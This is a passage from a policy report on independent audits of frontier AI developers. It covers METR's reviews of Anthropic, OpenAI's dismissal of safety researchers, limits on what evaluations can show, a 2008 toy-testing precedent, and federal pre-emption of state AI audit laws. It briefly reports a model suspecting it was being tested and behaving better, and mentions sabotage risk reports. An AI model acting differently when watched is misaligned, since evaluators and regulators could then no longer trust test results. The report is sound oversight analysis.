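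"Independent of the AI industry" is also hard to define. METR, which investigated OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, takes no payment for its evaluations, but its home page names five developers that have given it free use of their models. A rule against accepting any benefit from developers could disqualify METR, one of the most experienced testers. A looser rule could admit a consultancy that earns most of its money helping businesses adopt AI.

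Under California's new laws, the state designates assessors (SB 813) and registers auditors (AB 1405). Designation lets the state turn away a weak assessor. A register mainly shows who is offering audits, and it could mislead a buyer who takes registration as proof of skill. Neither law removes the shortage of testers. Ziosi (2026) concludes in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* that California will need to strengthen its supply of evaluation and assessment.

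### What METR could see and what it could publish

The best evidence on access comes from arrangements Anthropic made voluntarily. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR studied how quickly the company's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw data on training and computing power and results from unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. It concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI itself caused most of the acceleration.

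METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have discovered this from published data, because the finding depended on models Anthropic had not released.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster.

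That second reason is serious, since publishing the details could worsen the problem METR described. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reader cannot tell whether a given cut protected the world or the company. A law could address this by giving a regulator the full report, or by letting a second tester read it and confirm in public that the evidence supports the conclusions.

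In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees office space, company computers and access close to that of its own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remain off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Who decides what it publishes |
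|---|---|---|
| 1 (SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit) | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
| 2 | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge in public |
| 3 (METR) | Access similar to an employee's | Much the same as level 2 |

SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Giving a newer partner less access is reasonable, but a power to approve what the tester publishes is harder to justify, because a tester hoping for better terms has an obvious reason not to annoy the company.

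These terms were an improvement on what Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for earlier. Both companies had promised evaluators editorial independence in September, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, the companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause can let the company block publication if it also decides what counts as confidential.

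### The dismissals at OpenAI

Testers also depend on the developer's employees to explain what they are looking at. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

In posts collected in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him in person he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents were thinking. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property,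 which he denied. All three researchers signed a letter saying they feared the dismissals would discourage their former colleagues from speaking openly.

OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a longer statement from 9 October, in which the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it was completing contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to working with them.

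The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not published the breach it alleges, and the researchers can't prove a motive. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee trying to help an investigator may well share something that company rules forbid. thezvi reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders had not seen OpenAI's investigation.

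Whoever is right, the dismissals give engineers at OpenAI a reason to tell testers as little as possible. The engineers know that three colleagues who worked with outside organisations lost their jobs, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong. A law can reduce the fear of speaking to testers by letting testers interview staff in private, stating what employees may share and forbidding retaliation against those who stay within the rules. The company should also have to give written reasons if it dismisses someone who has recently spoken to a tester.

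### How many people can do the work

There is no reliable count of qualified testers. Anthropic listed METR, SecureBio and Faculty (an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture) as its partners in October, and was in talks with others, including Hugging Face. Several of these organisations would also work with Anthropic's competitors.

As a rough estimate, if each of five very large developers needed a team the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic, testing would take 30 people. Independent back-checks by teams of the same size would take another 30. Even 60 testers could be hard for a country to find, because each would have to understand frontier models well enough to argue with the engineers who built them, and the developers can offer such people far higher pay.

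Some safeguards that developers want would make the shortage worse. Reuters reports that they discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent testers from sharing staff between clients.

People also move between the organisations that write the rules, do the testing and are tested. Since working on the Carnegie report on California's law, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the state's Office of Emergency Services. These moves are not improper, and a tester who has worked at a laboratory knows where to look for problems. But an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer next year has much the same conflict of interest as a firm that hopes for another contract. A waiting period before such moves would help, but it would also deter some people from becoming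 testers.

### What an evaluation can establish

A test that finds a capability is much stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. If a tester gets a model to break into a secure computer, the model can do it, whatever anyone later argues about the methods.

Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a weapon in 300 different ways and it refuses every time. Statisticians divide three by the number of attempts in such cases, so the tester can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 300, or 1%. But if people made a million similar requests, a failure rate just under 1% would still mean almost 10,000 dangerous answers. This estimate also assumes that the tester's requests resemble those of real attackers, who may be more patient and inventive.

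A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers that it suspected they were testing it. Testers can make the test more realistic. They can also look inside the model for signs that it recognises the test, which is another reason why access to more than its answers matters.

Judging risk from a test result takes further steps, and each can go wrong. METR's estimate for Anthropic relied partly on an index of tasks that are easy to check, which METR warned could exaggerate the real improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees had guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR considered this very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions, and found that one part of the company's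 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that it is hard to predict how people will use or misuse a system in different settings, and that experts agree on little about which risks matter most. It therefore treats good assessment as a policy problem as well as a measurement problem. Testers can't honestly certify a model as "safe", so a legislature could instead ask them to state which dangerous abilities they looked for, how hard they tried, what they could not see and what they found.

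Reviews also depend on the developer's good faith. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts that Anthropic chose to share. METR said at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. This is a strong argument for legal powers to demand documents, because the developers most in need of testing are the least likely to cooperate.

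### What advocates can influence after the vote

Press coverage of a new law will probably focus on the requirement that AI companies submit to independent testing. Officials then have to decide who counts as independent, usually with much less press attention. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its licensing rules, and officials would have to publish a draft and consider public comments. The companies will certainly comment, so a campaign that disbands once the law is signed leaves the definition of a conflict of interest largely to them.

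Advocates can ask for rules that count free computing credits from a developer as a benefit the tester must disclose, even if the rules do not forbid them. They can also ask officials to assign the tester, or at least to require the developer to keep the same one for a fixed term. Officials could also set aside money for back-checks. In Gujarat, these covered only a fifth of the readings and still seemed to help keep auditors honest.

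Contracts with testers also deserve attention. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose redactions and limits on access. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking that evaluators have full independence, broad access and protection from retaliation by the companies, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. If a regulator adopted a standard contract with these terms, a small tester would not have to negotiate them alone against a company with a large legal team.

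Campaigners and their donors can also pay to train more testers. They should be careful about trying to get their own allies appointed, because a tester that both sides find slightly inconvenient would be more useful to the campaign. Trump administration officials have distrusted evaluators with links to effective altruism, and opponents could dismiss a damaging report if the people who wrote it had campaigned for the law.

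### Signs of a captive tester

The clearest warning in Gujarat was that the pollution levels auditors reported clustered just below the legal limit, even though real pollution varied widely. If an AI tester's results regularly fall just below the threshold for stronger safeguards, a regulator should order a back-check. The pattern alone would not prove misreporting, since a developer may deliberately stop training a model before it reaches the threshold.

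Price is another clue to whether a test is thorough. If a test would cost $2 million to do properly and a firm offers it for $500,000, the firm is either subsidising the work or leaving some of it out. A regulator that knows roughly how many staff hours and how much computing power a proper test needs can tell that the price is too low to cover the work without reading the report.

A tester that never complains about access is also suspicious. Every developer has secrets, so if a report lists no limits, the tester probably either asked for little or agreed not to mention what it could not see. The handling of drafts matters too. According to РБК-Україна, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions had not changed, but a regulator that held the original draft could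 check this.

A tester's record over several years is more informative than any single report. For example, in March, METR (2026) found that a report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models generally presented its evidence clearly, but in May it rejected the reasoning in part of another. A tester that has never publicly disagreed with a client may simply have had careful clients. But if developers also keep replacing the testers that do disagree, the regulator should choose the testers instead.

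## Keeping the duty alive after it is enacted

Even skilled, honest testers can't help if officials postpone the tests or a later law cancels them. The United States has required outside laboratories to test children's products since 2008, but for three years it was unclear how much of that requirement would survive.

### The toy recalls of 2007

In June 2007 RC2 recalled 1.5 million Thomas & Friends wooden trains and accessories because their paint contained lead, which can damage a child's brain. In August Mattel, then the world's largest toymaker, recalled about 1.5 million Fisher-Price toys for the same reason, and then more than 18 million toys with magnets. If a child swallows two magnets, they can pull together through the wall of the gut and tear it. In November an importer recalled about 4 million sets of Aqua Dots, craft beads whose coating turned into a sedative when children swallowed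 them.

The regulator, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), lacked the staff to catch such problems. It had about 400 employees, fewer than half as many as in 1980, and only one full-time toy tester. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)*, Congress acted because of alarm about the toys and concern about the regulator.

Consumers Union, Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups had wanted a stronger regulator for years. Bereaved parents made the case hard to ignore. Linda Ginzel and Boaz Keysar had founded Kids In Danger after their son Danny died in 1998 in a portable crib that collapsed at his childminder's home. The maker had recalled that model five years earlier, but neither the parents nor the childminder knew.

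The House passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act by 424 votes to 1 and the Senate by 89 to 3. President George W. Bush signed it on 14 August 2008. The main toy trade association had itself called for mandatory testing, apparently to win back worried parents.

### How the testing duty works

The Act covers products meant for children aged 12 and under. Testing goes like this:

1. The CPSC publishes the conditions a laboratory must meet to test for a particular hazard, such as lead paint.
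2. The maker or importer sends samples to an accredited laboratory that the CPSC has accepted.
3. If the samples pass, the maker issues a certificate based on the results. Without one, it cannot legally sell the product.
4. The maker has the product tested again at intervals, and whenever it changes the design or materials in a way that could affect safety.

Toy laboratories apply limits that Congress wrote into the Act, so unlike AI assessors, they don't have to decide what counts as acceptable. For example, the limit on lead in any part a child could touch was 600 parts per million from February 2009, 300 from that August and 100 from August 2011.

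The maker chooses and pays the laboratory, and can even own it, as Mondaq's *Getting the Lead Out* explains. The CPSC must first be satisfied that the owner can't influence the results. In 2009 it approved several laboratories owned by Mattel, the company behind some of the largest recalls. Mattel could then test its toys in-house, but a carpenter who had never used lead paint had to pay an outside laboratory.

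### The small makers' revolt

If a laboratory charges $1,000 to test one toy design, a company that sells 500,000 of the toys pays a fifth of a cent per toy, while a carpenter who sells 100 pays $10, which may be more than the profit on each. Small makers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance and called 10 February 2009, when much of the testing was due to start, "National Bankruptcy Day".

Besides the cost, they objected that the Act treated a wooden rattle from Vermont the same as a shipload of painted trains, although the dangerous toys had mostly come from mass producers. It also covered products that children were unlikely to swallow, such as bicycles and library books. The CPSC could exempt a material from the lead limit only if a child would absorb no lead from it, and almost no material could meet that condition.

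The lead limit applied to existing stock too, so goods that had been legal to sell became illegal overnight. Some charity shops threw out old children's books. Dealers withdrew child-sized motorbikes because of lead in the metal parts, and critics warned that children would ride adult machines, which were much more likely to kill them. Critics also argued that a small regulator was spending its time on requests for exemptions instead of looking for serious hazards. The blog Safety and Common Sense (2011) predicted that the "crushing costs" of testing would drive small firms out of business, but there is no reliable count of how many closed.

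### Three years of postponement

Eleven days before National Bankruptcy Day, the CPSC voted 2 to 0 for a one-year suspension of the tests for total lead content, phthalates (chemicals that soften plastic) and the new toy standard. Kelley Drye's *CPSC Issues Stay Of Enforcement For Certain Testing & Certification Requirements* attributes the decision mainly to an overwhelming number of comments and questions.

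In December 2009 the CPSC extended the suspension of testing for lead content to February 2011, though it let testing begin in 2010 for bicycle helmets, bunk beds, rattles and dive sticks, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *CPSC Extends the Stay of Enforcement for Many Children's Products* (2009). In February 2011 it voted 4 to 1 to extend the suspension again, to the end of the year, according to Crowell & Moring's *CPSC Votes To Extend Stay of Certification and Third Party Testing Requirements* (2011). Congress had wanted the testing to start within six months of the Act, so for most products it started almost three years late.

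Two things limited the damage. Makers still had to obey the lead limit, so a company that sold a toxic toy was breaking the law whether or not a laboratory had tested it. The CPSC also never suspended the tests for the worst hazards. Its *Notice of Stay of Enforcement of Testing and Certification Requirements* (2009) left the tests for lead paint, cribs and pacifiers in force.

Consumer groups also prevented an early weakening of the phthalate ban. The CPSC's lawyers had decided that shops could keep selling old stock containing the banned chemicals. Public Citizen and the Natural Resources Defense Council sued, and in February 2009 a federal judge ruled that the ban covered old stock too.

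### What Congress changed in 2011

President Obama signed a set of amendments on 12 August 2011. Bloomberg Law's *CPSC Moves on Regulations as Businesses Work to Comply With Testing Demands* attributes them largely to industry discontent. They answered much of the critics' case:

- The 100 parts per million limit did not apply to goods made before it took effect, as Duvall, Yeung and Zilioli (2011) explain in *Fixing the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act*.
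- Ordinary books no longer needed outside testing.
- Makers could test "representative" samples in place of random ones, according to Kelley Drye's *New Consumer Products Law Provides Limited Relief*, and the CPSC had to look for ways to cut the cost.
- A firm with sales of up to $1 million could get cheaper tests or an exemption for products it made in small numbers. (Ceramic Industry's *SGCDpro Assists with Legislative Transitions* puts the limit at 10,000 units a year, but the Act says 7,500.)

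Small firms still had to use outside laboratories to test for lead paint, hazards in cribs and pacifiers, and a few other serious dangers. A commissioner's statement published by the CPSC notes that Congress had refused numerous calls to halt or gut the testing rule. That November the agency issued detailed rules on repeat testing. *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification* (2011) explains that the agency decided not to make companies verify the laboratories' work because it intended to do that itself.

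The amendments probably saved the testing duty. Removing the examples that made it look absurd also removed much of the sympathy for repeal. Campaigners who treat every amendment as sabotage could end up defending the parts of a law most likely to discredit it.

### Whether children became safer

The CPSC counted 172 toy recalls in the 2008 fiscal year and 38 in 2012, and recalls over lead fell from 19 to 3. It is unclear how much of this drop outside testing caused, because total recalls had already fallen to about 50 in 2009, when the CPSC had suspended most of the new tests. The lead paint test was in force by then and may have contributed, as may higher penalties and retailers' demands for safer toys after 2007. The number of recalls also depends on how hard officials look for unsafe toys.

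The estimated number of toy-related injuries treated in emergency departments rose from 235,000 in 2008 to about 265,000 in 2012. Many came from falls, often off scooters, which lead testing could not prevent. Lead harms children slowly and rarely sends them to hospital, so these figures can't show whether the Act reduced that harm. The evidence suggests that fewer toys with lead paint reached the shops, but it doesn't show how much healthier children became or whether the benefit justified the cost to small makers.

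### How an enacted duty weakens

Delay weakened the toy law more than anything else did, and it would weaken an AI audit requirement even more. Toys still had to meet the lead limit while the lead test was suspended. If Illinois postponed its audits, developers would still have to follow their own safety frameworks, but those could commit them to very little.

Exemptions can fix problems with a testing duty or make it ineffective. Exempting small toy firms from some tests did little harm because the dangerous mass-produced toys were still tested in a laboratory. In AI, the largest companies make the most dangerous products, so the exemptions to worry about are those that would help them, such as a looser definition of a "material" deviation.

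A testing duty can also remain law while the agency that enforces it shrinks. The CPSC's budget rose from $80 million in 2008 to $118 million in 2010, which helped it accept laboratories and write rules. But in May 2025 President Trump dismissed three of its five commissioners, leaving fewer people to oversee a testing duty that had not changed.

Illinois has partly protected itself against tight budgets. Under the Illinois General Assembly text, large developers share the state emergency agency's costs of administering the Act. The agency can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing a disclosure statement, without waiting for the Attorney General. Yet a full year of these fines would total $365,000, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the more serious penalties still depend on the Attorney General's willingness to sue.

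*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happens to reforms after they pass. The American tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes, but later Congresses opened new ones. Airline deregulation lasted, partly because new airlines had built their businesses on it and would have fought to keep it. Testing laboratories and auditors could similarly support outside testing because they earn money from it. However, they may defend the duty for the wrong reasons, and an auditor has no incentive to complain that the audits are too easy.

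Someone without a financial stake therefore has to keep watching. The consumer group U.S. PIRG has published a report on dangerous toys almost every year since the 1980s, and Kids In Danger reviews recalls annually. This work takes a few people who know the subject and some funding that doesn't depend on a crisis.

Campaigns often lack money and people once a law has passed. Donors think they have won, volunteers have no vote to influence, and experienced staff leave to work on the next bill. The regulated companies keep their lawyers because they have to comply with the law. Before the final vote, while donors are still paying attention, a campaign for AI testing could set aside two or three years of salary for one person to keep working on the law after it passes.

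### Executive Order 14365

States that regulate AI also face opposition from the federal government. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Attorney General to create a task force that would do nothing except contest AI laws passed by the states. A state whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to leftover money from a $42.5 billion broadband programme. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, according to Broadband Breakfast.

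An executive order cannot repeal a state law, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, pointed out in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). The administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

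The first target was Colorado, which had passed a law against discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the law forced companies to discriminate. In its complaint, it also objected to "onerous policy, assessment, and disclosure requirements", as Prentzel (2026) reports in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*.

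No court ruled on those arguments. On 14 May Colorado's governor signed a replacement law that mostly requires companies to notify people. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Businesses had disliked the original law from the start, so other pressures may have contributed, but the episode shows that a lawsuit can weaken a duty even if it doesn't succeed.

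In August the department also backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The department does not appear to have sued over the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois.

A White House letter was enough to stop a frontier AI bill in Utah. The bill, proposed by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Opposing the White House did not end Fiefia's career, as he beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary by 69.5% to 30.5%.

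### Arguments over compelled disclosure

A company that challenged the Illinois Act would probably start with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. xAI argued that Colorado's disclosure rules were compelled speech, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026).

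Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements, courts have been fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. They are stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not force social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and misinformation.

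Parts of the Illinois Act fall on each side of this line. Whether a developer carried out a promised test is a matter of fact, but the Act makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and whether a model poses such a risk is much more disputed. A developer could also object to posting an auditor's criticism of it on its own website. Supporters can reply that public companies have long had to publish their auditors' opinions on their accounts.

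The Act allows a court to strike down one provision and keep the others. If a judge struck down only the publication requirement, developers might still have to hire auditors and show the reports to officials. But outsiders would lose their best way of checking whether the audits were any good.

A challenger could also argue that Illinois is regulating the whole country. The Constitution limits state laws that burden interstate commerce, and xAI complained that Colorado's law reached any AI system affecting a single resident, wherever the company built it. The Illinois audit clause also does not require the developer to be based in the state. This argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that set conditions for pork from pigs raised elsewhere.

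### Pre-emption by Congress

Congress could end the Illinois audit without any of these arguments. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. States would keep their general laws and their rules on how people use AI, and could still protect children.

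That clause was narrower than the June draft, which would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI models. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said the draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, wrote to Congress against the freeze.

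Unlike the June freeze, which had an end date, the July bill was permanent. Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the market for federal verifiers would take years to set up. For the simpler yearly audit, the gap depends on when the bill is signed. If the president had signed the July text on 1 July 2027, the Illinois audit would have been cancelled six months before it was due to begin, and the federal one would have started in July 2028. AVERI, the AI auditing institute, suggested keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. That would close the gap without changing anything else in the bill.

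Trahan's outline of 19 November would make the federal standard a minimum instead of a maximum, so it would override only weaker state laws. Her co-author, Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

Under a federal floor, courts would still have to decide which law is more protective. A developer that breached the FRONTIER Act's audit or reporting duties could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, far above the Illinois maximum, so a judge who compared the two laws as a whole might call the federal one stronger. But Illinois would require audits of some companies that the federal bill leaves out. For example, a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but fall below the federal spending threshold. Congress could avoid years of litigation by requiring courts to compare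 the laws duty by duty and count wider coverage as stronger protection.

State officials could also help enforce a federal duty. The July bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and seek penalties. The Illinois Act lets a developer comply with an approved federal law instead, but breaking that law is then also a violation in Illinois. A federal ceiling could remove the states' role in enforcement.

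### One national rule or many

Technology companies argue that a single rule would be cheaper and clearer. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at a debate on 1 December that states might define AI products differently, and that the confusion would cost small businesses the most. He cited online safety rules that require companies to check users' ages but restrict the data they need to do so (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025) adds that a patchwork of state laws protects large companies from start-ups, because large companies have the legal departments to cope with it.

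CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out. It also covers AI laws of every kind, so it is little help in estimating the cost of an audit that only a few companies need.

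The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier laws than for AI laws in general, because the three state laws are nearly identical and start-ups are exempt from the Illinois audit. The argument would become stronger if Massachusetts required evaluations every 120 days and other states chose different schedules. Testers are scarce, and making them repeat the same work for five states would be wasteful.

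States answer that they acted because Congress did not. Without Illinois, no American law would require an outside audit of a frontier developer. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy" and said of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. LawAI, a legal research group, opposed the June draft but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

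Fiefia concedes that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks the Illinois audit covers. The states' best argument for keeping their audits is therefore about timing. A good federal test might well be better than several state ones, but neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive law within a year. If a promise of federal testing displaced the state audits before Congress passed such a law, there would be no compulsory test.

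### The wait for the first Illinois audit

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework do not start until 1 January 2028. In 2027, the Act requires only paperwork and incident reports. Large developers must file disclosure statements, pay fees and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

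The first results may take much longer to appear. The Act requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor from that date but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. A developer could apparently hire one in December 2028, receive the report in mid-2029 and publish it 30 days later. Publication would then come three years after the governor signed the Act, about as long as most toymakers waited for the lead test.

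Opponents have that whole period to seek a postponement, a court order or a federal override. Supporters can use it to ask developers to name their auditors early and the agency to publish guidance on how soon an audit should finish. Utah's legislators are considering whether to make audits mandatory, and their decision may depend on whether Illinois seems serious about its own audit requirement.

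### Dated checks on the Illinois duty

Anyone can follow most of these checks from public documents. The Act sets the start dates of 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2028 and the deadline of 1 January 2029. The other dates are reasonable times to look.

| Date | Sign that the duty is alive | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2027 | The agency's public list of filers includes every leading developer | There is no list, or a large developer is missing |
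| 31 May 2027 | The legislature's spring session ends with the audit date unchanged | A bill postpones the audits or narrows who needs one |
| 1 July 2027 | The agency has issued guidance on incident reports and on which federal laws, if any, can replace the Act | Developers have to guess, or the agency accepts a federal law without comparable audits |
| 31 March 2028 | Large developers have published their frameworks and named their auditors | Companies say they are still looking for an auditor |
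| 1 January 2029 | The agency publishes its first yearly report, with incident totals and recommended changes | The report is late or contains only generalities |
| 31 July 2029 | Every large developer has posted its first audit summary and redacted report | Reports are missing, or the redactions hide the findings |
| 31 December 2029 | The Attorney General has acted on any missing audit or serious breach, or explained why not | An auditor reported a serious breach and nothing followed |

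A lack of lawsuits by the end of 2029 would be ambiguous, because companies might simply be complying. The audit reports should help settle the question. If they describe small deviations that the companies then fixed, the duty is probably working. If every report is spotless and lists no limits on what the auditor could see, the Attorney General should ask for the auditors' working papers.
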